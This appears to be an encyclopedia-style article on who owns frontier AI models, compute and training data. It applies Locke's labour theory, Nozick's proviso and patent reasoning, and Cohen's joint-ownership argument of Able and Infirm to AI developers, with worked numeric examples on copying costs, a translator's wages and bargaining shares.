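# Property rights and collective control over frontier AI models, compute and training data

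## What there is to own in a frontier AI system

Property rights in artificial intelligence are the claims that people, companies and states make over AI systems and the resources used to build them. The dispute is sharpest over frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models and treat them as private property. Critics argue that the models, or the data and computing power behind them, should belong to everyone, or that the public should at least be able to veto what developers do with them. Both sides draw on a much older argument about who may fence off common land and what that person owes everyone else. Unlike a field, an AI model can be copied by anyone who holds the right file, so arguments about land need checking before they are applied to AI.

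### The parts of the system

Developers make a model by collecting a very large body of text, images, code and other material, called the training data, and training the model on it. During training, specialized chips adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the material well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the training data or the developer. The chips, the data centers around them and the electricity they use are called compute. Most customers never see the weights, training data or compute. They send questions over the internet to a model running in a data center and pay for the answers.

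"Who owns AI?" can therefore be about the general method, the training data, the compute, the weights, access to the running model, or the company.

No one can own machine learning as a general method, but OpenAI can arguably own its model GPT-4 and license it on whatever terms it likes. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) describes AI in the broadest sense as a set of mathematical and statistical ideas too fundamental for intellectual property law to cover, and contrasts it with the particular things people build from those ideas. US trademark officials made a similar distinction when they refused to register "GPT" for OpenAI, reasoning that the letters name a general type of technology.

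Developers keep secret the know-how that turns a public method into a finished product, such as which experiments worked and which data helped. They spend much of their money acquiring it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. A rival that learned the results of the other experiments could repeat OpenAI's success for a fraction of the cost.

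Training data usually has several claimants. Users of the forum site Reddit write the posts, Reddit acquires rights in them through its terms of service, and Google pays Reddit $60 million a year to use them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) examined 24 major deals of this kind and found that only seven paid the people who created the material.

The company is a separate object of ownership. A shareholder in an AI developer owns part of the firm and may receive part of its profits, but has no right to a copy of the weights. A share also gives its holder little say in how the firm is run. Furendal notes that managers arguably hold the real control in large listed companies, and that some founders have kept a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta.

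### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Since the jurist Tony Honoré's essay "Ownership" (1961), many legal theorists have treated ownership as a bundle of separable rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) follows them. Five of these rights matter for AI: the rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, transfer it, manage it (decide who may use it and how), and take the income from it. Different parties can hold these rights over the same thing, as in rented housing. The tenant uses the flat and can exclude strangers, the landlord collects the rent and can sell the building, and a bank with a mortgage can force a sale if the landlord stops paying.

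AI developers live with similar splits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents some of its compute from Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google keeps the title to those chips and takes the rent, while Anthropic has the use of them for the length of the contract. Anthropic's weights may sit in the memory of Google's machines, but owning the machines does not entitle Google to copy them. A customer who subscribes to Claude gets a limited permission to use the model and no right at all to inspect or resell it. (The legal status of weights is itself unsettled, and a later section deals with it.)

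Some theorists think the bundle picture misses the core of ownership, which they take to be the right to exclude others. Others, among them Larissa Katz and Hanoch Dagan, put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for a thing. If a government let a developer keep its weights secret but required official approval for every release, the developer would still be a full owner on the exclusion view, but on the agenda-setting view it would have lost a good part of its ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an analogy from town planning, where the owner of a building in a historic district may run it as a shop or a hotel but may not knock it down. If public agencies made enough further decisions of that kind, the "owner" would in effect be a steward of society's decisions. Collective control, meaning any arrangement that gives people other than the developer a say or a veto, thus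 comes in degrees and does not require taking away the developer's title.

### Rival and excludable goods

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a sandwich, and non-rival if it does not, as with a theorem. It is excludable if its holder can in practice stop others from using it. The parts of an AI system differ in both properties.

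| | Holder can keep others out | Hard to keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Chips, data centers and electricity; time on a running model; shares and votes in the company (compare: a fenced field) | Upkeep and quality of openly shared data (compare: fish in the ocean) |
| Non-rival | Secret weights; know-how; private archives | The general method; published weights; text on the open web |

Some of these placements are unstable. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data non-rival in principle and only partly excludable, because a holder can restrict access but copies are easy to make. Data is particularly difficult to sell because buyers cannot judge its quality without seeing it, and seeing it lets them copy it. But websites increasingly use consent protocols to refuse the programs that collect pages for AI training, which moves some of the open web toward the left-hand column.

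The top right cell holds what economists call common-pool resources, which can be used up and are hard to keep people from using. Downloading a dataset does not wear it out, but Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that somebody has to supply the labor and equipment to host, document and curate it. Data can also become less useful. Once the questions from a public test have leaked into training data, a good score on that test means little for anyone, including the people who leaked them.

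Weights are excludable only while their holder keeps them secret. A developer who publishes them, creating an open-weight model, gives up the ability to exclude others and cannot regain it once other people have downloaded the file. Competitors can capture a little of the value of even secret weights through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers so that it acquires some of that model's abilities.

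### A billion dollars to train, almost nothing to copy

Suppose a developer spends a billion dollars on training a model. That is a little above current estimates for a single training run. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive runs up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

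Let the model have one trillion weights, the size of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through what it takes to run a model of this kind. At half a byte per weight the file comes to

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes,

which fits on a single ordinary drive. Over a one-gigabit connection it crosses in 4,000 seconds, or a little more than an hour. The second copy costs next to nothing, and so does the thousandth.

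Answers are another matter. Epoch AI assumes that the model runs on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips, and chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the chips have to read through the weights in memory again and again as it does so. By serving many people in parallel, one rack manages about 400,000 tokens per second on fairly short requests. If each user expects at least 35 tokens per second, the rack has room for

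400,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 11,400 users at once.

The next user has to wait, or everyone's answers slow down. Long requests are far more demanding. An AI agent working on a large task by itself reads about 128,000 tokens at a time. For requests of that length, Epoch AI estimates that the total output of the chips it studied falls from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million. A fortyfold drop would leave our rack able to serve fewer than 300 users.

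So the weights are non-rival, but use of the capability is partly rival, because an extra user takes nothing from others only while chips are idle. In 2026, chips seem to be idle less and less often. Epoch AI's proxies for demand were growing about tenfold a year in May, against 3.4-fold for capacity, though it called the comparison highly uncertain and thought existing chips could still cover the world's shorter requests. Rental prices also suggest that fewer chips are idle. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the rent for an Nvidia chip launched in 2022 had risen by around 30 percent since November, though aging chips normally get cheaper. A later estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, is that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time, or at most about one for every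 fifty people on Earth.

If someone copies a developer's weights, the developer can still do everything it did before, unlike a farmer who can no longer plant a field that someone else occupies. The developer loses only its position as the sole seller, but that loss may be serious. If anyone could run a copy, competition would push the price of answers down toward the cost of the chips, and the developer might never recover the billion dollars it spent. This is the usual economic case for letting it exclude others. The usual reply is that exclusion also keeps out people whom the owner could have given a copy at no cost. But publishing a 500-gigabyte file of weights does little for people who lack the compute to run it.

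### Who holds what at the end of 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, according to the organization's *Our latest work*. Both companies sell access to their models and keep the weights private.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general index, against about three months in a comparison from October 2025, so on this measure the gap had not closed. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open-weight model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag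 of four to seven months in the same field. Chinese companies also build the largest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026). If these lags hold, the leading companies have exclusive possession of any given level of capability for well under a year, and they have to keep improving their models to stay ahead.

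Compute has fewer owners and is harder to obtain. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these companies for compute, so the strongest weights and the chips that run them mostly have different owners. Google is an exception because it has its own frontier developer. Entry is expensive for newcomers. Epoch AI estimates the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, and Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

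### Five regimes

All of this describes who holds things now. Who ought to hold them is a question about property regimes, and five come up repeatedly in the debate:

- Unowned: nobody has a claim to the thing, and anyone may use it or, where that is possible, take it.
- Private ownership: a person or firm decides what happens to the thing and may shut others out.
- Common ownership: everyone may use the thing and no one may shut others out, as with a public park.
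- Joint ownership: the thing belongs to all together and may be used only with the agreement of all, so each has a veto. The philosopher G. A. Cohen used the term in this sense.
- Public ownership: a state or another public body holds the title on behalf of its people, as with a military base.

The Stanford Encyclopedia groups the last two under "collective property", but only joint ownership gives each owner a veto. A government can close a public supercomputer over the objections of a minority, whereas a single joint owner could keep it switched off. Public title does not guarantee public control. Furendal warns that a small political elite can abuse "collective" ownership where the state is undemocratic.

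The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued against common ownership in 1968, saying that herders on an open pasture will ruin it because each gets the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. The political economist Elinor Ostrom answered that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She documented fisheries, irrigation systems and alpine meadows that groups with defined membership had managed for generations, some for centuries, under rules they made themselves. Hardin's argument doesn't apply to published model weights, because copying them doesn't use them up. It does apply to a shared pool of chips, where somebody has to decide who gets how much, as the groups Ostrom studied did with their resources.

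### Locke's argument from labor

Appropriation turns something that was not private property into private property. Critics call it enclosure when the thing used to be open to all. John Locke gave the classic defense of appropriation in his *Second Treatise* (1689). He argued that God gave the earth to mankind in common, but that each person owns his own body and therefore his labor, and makes a thing his by joining his labor to it. He does not need everyone else's consent, Locke reasoned, because people would have starved if they had needed it to eat acorns. The title holds, though, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". A man who drinks from a river harms nobody, because he leaves plenty of water for others. Robert Nozick later reworked this condition, now known as the Lockean proviso, into a test of whether an appropriation leaves others worse off than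 they would otherwise be.

Locke's example of drinking from a river, which leaves enough for everyone else, fits non-rival goods better than land, since training a model on a web page leaves the page unchanged. His argument that labor creates ownership is harder to apply. He said the labor in a loaf of bread includes that of the people who broke the oxen and felled the timber for the plow, and a model has at least as many contributors. He also held that the turf his servant cut belonged to him. By that reasoning, a company would own what its paid engineers make, but it would have no claim to the labor of the people who wrote the training data, most of whom never worked for it.

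## Nozick's medical researcher: owning something newly made

Locke's examples are acorns, turf and river water, which existed before anyone claimed them, whereas a frontier model does not exist until its developer trains it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered a closer case, in which a medical researcher makes a new drug out of common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick argued that the researcher's ownership is legitimate even if other people need the drug to stay alive. If the same reasoning covers AI developers, the public has a much weaker claim on their models than it would have on a fenced-off field.

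### The entitlement theory

Nozick's book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does not redistribute wealth. That conclusion rests on his entitlement theory, which consists of three principles:

- Justice in acquisition: how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned before.
- Justice in transfer: how an owner may pass a thing on, for example by sale or gift.
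- Rectification: what people must do to put right a breach of the rules on acquisition or transfer.

Anyone who holds a thing through an unbroken series of just steps is entitled to it, no matter how little they need it or how much more they have than others. In Nozick's best-known example, the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain collects $250,000 from fans who pay to watch him play. He is entitled to the money because the fans owned it and chose to give it to him.

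An AI company can tell a similar story. It rented chips, hired engineers at agreed wages, paid its electricity bills and found willing customers. The story is weaker for training data, because many of the writers never agreed to the use of their work. If the company took that work unjustly, as authors discussed in a later section claimed, it owes the writers rectification. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) criticizes Nozick for soon forgetting about rectification and assuming that people acquired their existing property justly.

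A sale only transfers an existing title, so at some point somebody must have taken a thing that nobody owned. Nozick describes things as coming into the world already attached to people who are entitled to them. Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, replied that this is false, because people create nothing out of nothing. The researcher's chemicals originally came out of the ground, as did the metals in an AI chip, so even the maker of something new needs an account of how the raw materials became private.

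Locke argued that labor creates ownership, but Nozick doubted it. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea then owns the sea or has just wasted the juice. He also asked why someone whose labor makes a thing more valuable should get the whole thing rather than just the added value. Nozick thought the crucial question was how an appropriation affects everyone else.

### The proviso

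Under Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso, taking an unowned thing creates no permanent property right if it worsens the position of people who are no longer free to use that thing. The taker can still acquire the right by compensating them so that they are no worse off overall.

Nozick worded his proviso to avoid an argument that would otherwise abolish all property in scarce things. Suppose that everyone who takes something must leave enough for others to take. Eventually a person, Z, finds nothing left. Y, who took the last piece, harmed Z and so had no right to it. X, who took the piece before, therefore left Y with nothing that Y could rightfully take, so X had no right either, and so on back to the first owner. Nozick's proviso avoids this result by counting only the loss of the free use of things, not the loss of the chance to own them, so Z cannot complain merely about having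 arrived too late to become an owner.

Nozick's main example of a breach is a waterhole. Nobody may appropriate the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. Nor may anyone buy all the drinkable water in the world, since no one may appropriate it all. If a man owns one of several waterholes and the others dry up through no fault of his, he loses the right to charge whatever he likes. In a note, Nozick adds that things would be different if the man's waterhole survived because of special precautions he had taken. Nozick doesn't explain why, but presumably without the precautions there would have been no water for anyone.

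The researcher is also the only supplier of something people need to survive, yet he passes the test. He used chemicals that are easy to get and left plenty for others. The sick had no drug before he made it, so they are no worse off than before if he refuses to sell. Nozick compares him to the only surgeon able to perform a certain operation. The surgeon has to eat, but he doesn't deprive his patients of anything by eating food that anyone can get. Nozick would also let someone buy the researcher's entire supply.

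Nozick's third, intermediate case is a person who finds a healing substance in a remote place and takes all of it. Nobody else was about to find it, so at first nobody is worse off. Over time, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, so Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might have to be limited, for example by restricting whether the substance can be left to heirs.

Some critics think the proviso does not belong in Nozick's theory. *The Lockean Proviso* (2020) argues that the two seriously conflict, and Crooked Timber points out that Nozick introduces his test of who is worse off only a few pages after rejecting theories that judge property by people's welfare. Nozick's answer is the example of the drug. The waterhole's owner and the researcher may cause the same number of deaths by refusing to sell, but only the waterhole's owner took something the others could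 have used without him. The proviso therefore still depends on what people did, and the resulting pattern of wealth or suffering does not settle whether someone has violated it. This seems a fair defense of the proviso's consistency with the theory, though it does not show that the proviso is the right rule.

### Which of them does a frontier developer resemble?

A developer that controls its model's weights looks like Nozick's researcher. The general training method is public, and crawling a web page leaves the original in place. Nobody had GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it, so anyone OpenAI refuses to serve loses nothing they could otherwise have used.

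The researcher's case depends on the ingredients being plentiful, whereas chips are scarce and a few large companies own most of them. A university that cannot get chips because developers have reserved them lacks something it needs. But chips are manufactured, and the university would have had none if nobody had built them. On Nozick's reasoning, then, buying them all up looks more like buying the researcher's whole supply of the drug than like fencing in a waterhole. The things in the supply chain that nobody made, such as minerals, water and land, are closer parallels to the waterhole.

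*Locke, Meet Claude* (Frazier, 2026) mostly uses Locke to defend AI companies and their users against government interference, but it is less forgiving about compute. Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, relies on a different rule of Locke's, that people should not take more than they can use before it spoils. He suggests that single firms' growing control of scarce compute may become a Lockean concern. He concedes that the owners will surely use the chips, so someone would have to work out what "spoilage" means for a data center. Nozick doubted that a rule against waste was needed once nobody was worse off.

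A developer could also become like the waterhole's owner if its arrival removed the alternatives. Suppose that hospitals adopt one company's model to read scans, let their old systems lapse and stop training radiologists. If the company then cuts them off, patients are worse off than if the model had never existed, whereas a drug researcher who refuses to sell leaves patients no worse off than if the drug had never existed. The company might rightly reply that the hospitals chose to depend on it, but the patients made no such choice.

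A harder case for Nozick is the misanthropic inventor who will not lend humanity his asteroid-destroying device. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian lists him among the usual objections to strong property rights and credits the proviso with solving such problems. It is difficult to see how it solves this one. Without the inventor there would be no device and the asteroid would hit anyway, so by the reasoning about the drug he may keep it in his garage. A company with the only model able to stop a cyberattack would be in the same position, provided that its own technology had not made the attack possible. (Nozick treats the imposing of risks under separate rules, which come up later.)

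### One worker, three baselines

Whether an appropriation makes someone worse off depends on the baseline, the situation it is compared with. Nozick admitted that fixing the baseline needed more investigation than he could give it. An example with made-up numbers shows how much the baseline matters.

A translator has an income of 50 in a world without the model. A company then trains a model that translates well and keeps the weights private. The translator's wage falls to 30, but many goods become cheaper, which is worth 15 to her, so she has 45. If the weights had been open, her wage would still have fallen to 30, but competition among sellers would have lowered prices further. The cheaper goods would then have been worth 25 to her, for a total of 55.

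| Baseline | Worker's total at the baseline | With the private model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Open model | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| No model, leaving out losses from competition | 50 − 20 = 30 | 45 | +15 |

Nozick's text supports the last row. He says the proviso does not cover the harm to a seller when someone else appropriates materials, makes the same product and competes with him. He even puts the word "worsen" in quotation marks. The translator is a seller of labor, and she remains free to offer it at whatever price she can get. Her loss of 20 therefore doesn't count, which leaves only the gain of 15 from cheaper goods. Nozick was presumably thinking of one tradesman losing customers to another, and he did not discuss a product that competes with a large part of the workforce at once. But his argument does not depend on how many sellers lose out. A reader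 who finds +15 an absurd description of the translator's year is therefore objecting to the exclusion itself.

The open-model row raises a different problem, because a fenced-off field would otherwise have stayed open, whereas no model existed before training. An open model would raise the translator from 50 to 55, and keeping it private lowers her from 55 to 45, so she gains 5 from the model's existence and loses 10 from exclusion. She had the 55 to lose if a rival was about to publish an equally good model, but not if no one would have paid for the training without the prospect of exclusive sales.

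Under Nozick's rule on compensation, the company would have to pay the translator 5 against the no-model baseline, or 10 against the open-model baseline, to leave her no worse off. But on Nozick's own reading it owes her nothing. Where a payment is due, other people's gains cannot replace it, because, as Cohen explains, the proviso differs from utilitarianism in requiring that nobody be worse off.

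Elsewhere Nozick seems to use a much lower baseline, a world without any private appropriation. He says the proviso will be breached only in catastrophes or on desert islands, because this baseline is so low compared with what a society with private property produces. If the translator could have earned 5 in such a world, her current 45 is a gain of 40, and almost nothing an AI company does to wages could violate the proviso.

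### Cohen's missing alternatives

Cohen accepted that an appropriation should be judged by its effect on others. He objected that Nozick compares it with only one alternative, in which everyone goes on using the thing in common.

Cohen imagines two people, A and B, who live off open land. He uses letters for the quantities, but suppose each gets 10 bushels of wheat. A fences off so much land that B cannot live on the rest, then offers B 11 bushels to work for him. Because A organizes the work well, output rises, and A keeps 15 bushels. B has one bushel more than before, so A has satisfied the proviso. B also has to take orders from A now, which Cohen thinks should matter to libertarians more than it does, but his comparison counts only wheat.

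Suppose B could have done the same thing. B would then have had 15 bushels and A 11, so A's only claim to the larger share is that he moved first. Perhaps B held back out of consideration for A. Or suppose B is the better organizer, and under B's ownership A would have had 17 bushels and B 14. A may still keep B off the land, though both end up with less. In another version, only B knows how to organize the work, and does so on A's land for 11 bushels while A collects 15 for having put up a fence. The two might also have run the land together, which Cohen calls a form of socialism. If they had owned the land jointly from the start, B could have refused permission for the fence and held out for more than 11 bushels, a possibility Cohen developed in his story of Able and Infirm.

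Several of these alternatives have counterparts in AI. Under Nozick's proviso, a laboratory gets no credit for delaying a model out of caution when a less careful rival goes ahead. It also makes no difference under the proviso whether a public laboratory with the same chips would have built a similar model and charged less for it.

The objection is weaker against the researcher than against A, as Cohen acknowledges in a footnote. The researcher leaves everyone exactly as well off as before, so he satisfies even Locke's original proviso, which is much stricter than Nozick's. Cohen warns that the drug example can make Nozick's rule seem more harmless than it is, since A's fence also satisfies it. He describes a still stricter rule, under which people may keep only what nobody else would want even after they have worked on it. Locke's river drinker passes that test, but the researcher fails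 because he could help patients by selling the drug cheaply. This criticism implies that he owes patients help, not that he has harmed them, and libertarians who accept a ban on harming people generally reject an enforceable duty to help them.

Cohen thought that a better proviso would not help the opponents of private property either. If the proviso compares an economic system with every reasonable alternative, somebody would always have done better under one of them, so every system fails. Public ownership of AI would fail if even one person would have prospered more as a shareholder in a private company. Cohen concluded that one should stop testing economic systems this way. He mentions John Rawls's difference principle as a test that some system can pass. A system passes if its worst-off group does at least as well as the worst-off group would under any alternative.

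### Two libertarian replies

Nozick defends comparing property with common use by arguing that property makes people so much more productive that even those who own nothing gain. He adds that property encourages experiments, because someone with a new idea does not have to persuade one central group to try it. This is a strong argument in AI research, where many early bets looked unpromising. Cohen answers that it makes a theory of rights depend on economic facts, which may not favor private property. He cites the economist Hal Varian, who argued that market-socialist arrangements would be more productive under certain conditions.

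*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, a more radical reply published in *Libertarian Papers*, largely accepts Cohen's attack on the proviso and gives up the proviso. Following the philosopher Jan Narveson, it treats ownership as a right to act without interference. On this view, the first person to use an unowned thing interferes with nobody, because nobody else was using it. Someone who arrives later has no more of a grievance than a moviegoer who finds a seat taken. B never had a right to a chance at owning the land, so A took nothing from him.

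This rules out Cohen's alternatives, but it also gives up Nozick's limit on owning the only waterhole in a desert. The article concedes that the only pond in a desert is "a weak point in libertarian theory", and its response is the hope that such cases will be rare and that unenforced moral duties will be enough to deal with them. This is a serious loss, since most people are more confident in their judgement about the waterhole than in any general theory of property.

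The first-come rule also gives AI developers less than it seems to. In a later exchange with Narveson, Cohen objected that a person can swim safely in a pond without owning the water, as long as others do not interfere. Likewise, a developer can train and run a model undisturbed without any right to stop others from building their own. Narveson (2022) similarly argues in *Privacy, Intellectual Property, and Rights* that the first discoverer's right does not shut out a person who makes the same discovery a week or a year later. So even a libertarian who would let the first arrival keep the whole pond would not let OpenAI forbid Google to reach the same capability independently.

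### Does a stricter proviso reach made things?

Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, keeps the proviso but makes it so strict that practically nobody owns any natural resource. Against Nozick, he imagines a nurse who plants a small metal ball in a patient's chest during a life-saving operation. The patient is better off than without the operation, but that benefit does not justify planting the ball. Spafford thinks Nozick makes the same mistake when he defends fencing off a particular piece of land by pointing to the benefits of property in general. Nozick's wording leaves it unclear whether he meant to test single appropriations or the whole system, but Spafford reads him as comparing the present with a world in which nobody ever appropriated anything.

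Spafford replaces that baseline with a world in which this particular owner never existed. Ownership passes the test only if no one would be worse off than in that world when everyone respects the owner's claims. Fencing a pond might benefit nearly everyone by preventing overfishing, but it fails the test if one person wanted a few weeks of free fish and has no use for the pond later.

Spafford then adds the condition that nobody may be worse off, whichever claims the owner later waives. Otherwise an owner could justify a claim by its overall benefits and then enforce only the parts that harm others. Hardly any claim to land, water or minerals meets both conditions.

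Ownership of something newly made is easier to justify, at least at first. Spafford considers someone who needs a kidney and a person who refuses to give one up. The refusal leaves the patient no worse off than if the other person had never existed, since there would then have been no kidney to take. He uses this to show that people can own their bodies, but the argument works just as well for a drug or a set of model weights, because neither would exist without its developer.

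Spafford can still apply his ban on property to made things because of their materials. If nobody owns the metals, nobody owns the chips made from them. According to *A Social Anarchist Issues a Challenge*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the ban makes no exception even for a toothbrush. Weights are less tied to particular matter, since the same numbers can sit on any drive. But a developer that did not own its drives would have no property right to invoke against someone who walked in and copied the weights.

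Spafford also amends his baseline to include the benefits someone has already provided, so that people cannot use old favors to excuse new harms. He uses this to explain why parents cannot own a child who would not exist without them. By the same logic, a developer that published its weights and later tried to withdraw permission to use them would be taking away something the public already had, while a developer that kept its weights secret from the beginning would not.

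The translator's wages are a borderline case. Spafford's test has no exemption for competition, and the translator has 45 where she would have had 50 if the company had never existed. The company can answer that its property claim did not lower her wage, which would have fallen to 30 with an open model too. The claim only kept goods from becoming even cheaper, and without the company they would not have become cheaper at all. This answer seems right on Spafford's terms, because his test is about the claims that an owner establishes. To object to the building of the model, the translator needs an argument other than the proviso.

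### How long may exclusion last?

Nozick's proviso and Spafford's both restrict a maker least when nobody else would have made the thing. In AI, somebody else usually makes it soon afterwards. Nozick addressed this problem in a short passage on patents. He argued that a patent takes nothing from people who would never have had the invention without the inventor, but does take something from people who invent the same thing on their own. They must be free to use and sell their own version, although they may have to prove that they worked independently. Once an invention is known, hardly anyone tries to reinvent it, and independence becomes hard to establish. Nozick therefore suggested that a patent should last about as long as independent discovery would have taken if nobody had heard of the invention.

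Lehto (2026), in *A Point So Fundamental*, calls this solution "somewhat ad hoc" and thinks Nozick never worked out a coherent view of intellectual property. Libertarians had no agreed view for him to adopt. Reason's *The Patent Question* reports that Ayn Rand wanted the first inventor to have an exclusive patent with a time limit, while Murray Rothbard wanted each independent inventor to have a perpetual right. Nozick's proposal combines Rand's time limit with Rothbard's protection for independent inventors.

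Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. If that lag measured the time to independent discovery, a developer could claim exclusive rights over a given level of capability for less than a year, compared with twenty years for an ordinary patent.

The measured lags probably understate how long independent invention would take. Nozick's test assumes that nobody has heard of the invention, whereas real rivals know what the leader has achieved, read what it publishes and hire its former staff. Some also train on its models' answers. But the lags could also overstate the time, because another closed laboratory may get there before any open-weight one. Nobody can observe the time Nozick asks for, but even tripling the measured lags gives only one to two years.

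The limit would apply to the capability and not to the file. No rival will ever arrive at the same trillion numbers by accident, so a claim to one particular set of weights deprives independent developers of nothing. At present developers protect their weights mainly by keeping them secret. Kinsella, in *Against Intellectual Property*, explains that a trade secret can in theory last indefinitely, but that independent invention or reverse engineering may destroy it. Secrecy thus already leaves independent inventors as free as Nozick wanted them to be. (Whether a company that trains on a rival's answers is working independently is the issue in Anthropic's complaint, discussed later.)

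Legal barriers to entry are more suspect on this view than secrecy is. Take the translator's figures as yearly amounts, and suppose that an equally good open model would appear after four months. If the law lets it appear, she gets the cheaper goods from then on, and the first developer never has to share anything. If a broad patent blocks the open model for the rest of the year, she goes without the extra 10 a year for eight months, which costs her

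10 × 8/12 ≈ 6.7.

A licensing rule that only established companies could satisfy would have the same effect. A follower of Nozick would need a reason for it beyond the developer's property rights, such as safety.

At the other extreme, Nozick's rule gives a developer ten years of exclusive rights if its rivals would have needed ten years to catch up. This is awkward because the longest protection goes to the company with the largest lead, which people worried about concentrated power would most like to restrain.

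Even when the time ran out, the public might not get much. A drug patent describes the drug, so other firms can make it once the patent expires. If a developer's exclusive right to a capability expired, the developer would still have the weights, and nothing in Nozick's theory would oblige it to hand them over. To demand the weights or forbid the training, people would need a claim that predates anything the developer made, like the one B would have had if the land had belonged to both of them from the start.

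## Cohen's Able and Infirm: joint ownership and the veto

In a 1986 paper, Cohen worked out what would happen if Able, who can farm, and Infirm, who cannot produce anything, had jointly owned the land from the start. Nozick thought that people who own themselves are bound to end up unequal, because the talented own what their talents bring them. Cohen asked whether that still follows when joint ownership gives the untalented a veto. The same question comes up when someone proposes a public veto over a technology that only a few companies can build.

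Some egalitarians reject self-ownership outright. Cohen (1995), in *Are freedom and equality compatible?*, considered this too hasty, since people still find the idea attractive after hearing that it conflicts with equality. He therefore accepted self-ownership provisionally and disputed only Nozick's assumption that the rest of the world starts out unowned.

### Two people and one field

Able and Infirm each own themselves, so Infirm cannot make Able work. Everything else belongs to them jointly, so Able cannot plant anything without Infirm's permission. Both will starve if nothing grows. Cohen stipulates that Able would die no later than Infirm, so Able cannot wait for Infirm to die and become the sole owner.

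The outcome depends on how much Able can grow. If he cannot feed even one person, both die. If he can feed one person but not two, Infirm dies either way, and Cohen assumes that Infirm lets Able farm, since only spite or envy would make him refuse. If Able can grow exactly enough for two, Infirm insists on his half and both barely survive. If Able can grow more than that, they have to bargain over the surplus.

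Suppose the harvest would be 10 units of food. Able's labor and Infirm's permission are both necessary, so without a deal each man gets nothing. If they are equally good at bargaining, each gets 5. If Able becomes twice as productive, the harvest rises to 20 and each gets 10. Both men have more food, but Able's share is still half because he needs Infirm's permission as much as he did before.

The general rule, which is the mathematician John Nash's solution for simple cases like this one, is that each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds:

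share = own fallback + (total − both fallbacks) ÷ 2.

Able can still get extra food if he dislikes the work, but it compensates him for the unpleasantness, not for his skill. If farming is as bad for him as losing 2 units of food, the 10-unit harvest is worth only 8 to the pair. Able takes 2 for his trouble and half of the 8, which makes 6, and Infirm gets 4.

An obvious alternative is to cut the field in half and let each man do as he likes with his part. David Miller's review of Cohen's book in the London Review of Books explains why Cohen was not satisfied with equal shares: he expected large inequalities to reappear quickly, and capitalist employment with them, probably within a generation. The rule above gives the same result on a small scale. If yields are proportional to area, Able can grow 5 units on his own half without asking anybody. A deal to farm the whole field adds another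 5, so Able ends up with 7.5 and Infirm with 2.5. (Cohen again has to prevent Able from waiting for Infirm's death, and suggests that Infirm reserve his half as a burial plot.)

| Who holds the field | Without a deal: Able, Infirm | With a deal: Able, Infirm |
|---|---|---|
| Able owns all of it | 10, 0 | No deal needed |
| Each owns half | 5, 0 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| Infirm owns four-fifths | 2, 0 | 6, 4 |
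| Both own it jointly | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Infirm is equally helpless in every row. He does better when Able can do less without him.

### Cohen's conclusion

Cohen did not recommend joint ownership. Under it, Able owns himself but may not plant a seed, or even stand anywhere, unless Infirm agrees. Cohen briefly considered answering that there is more to life than economics, but everything people do takes up space, and the two men jointly own all the space. Able's self-ownership is therefore merely formal, because he can do nothing without Infirm's agreement.

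Cohen then compared Able with a worker in Nozick's book who has no property and must sell his labor or starve. Nozick regards this worker as free and thinks he has no just grievance as long as he is no worse off than he would have been if everything had remained open to common use. Even if nobody hires him and he dies, Nozick can say that he would have died in that world too. Yet if other people own everything, the worker, like Able, needs somebody's permission before he can do anything.

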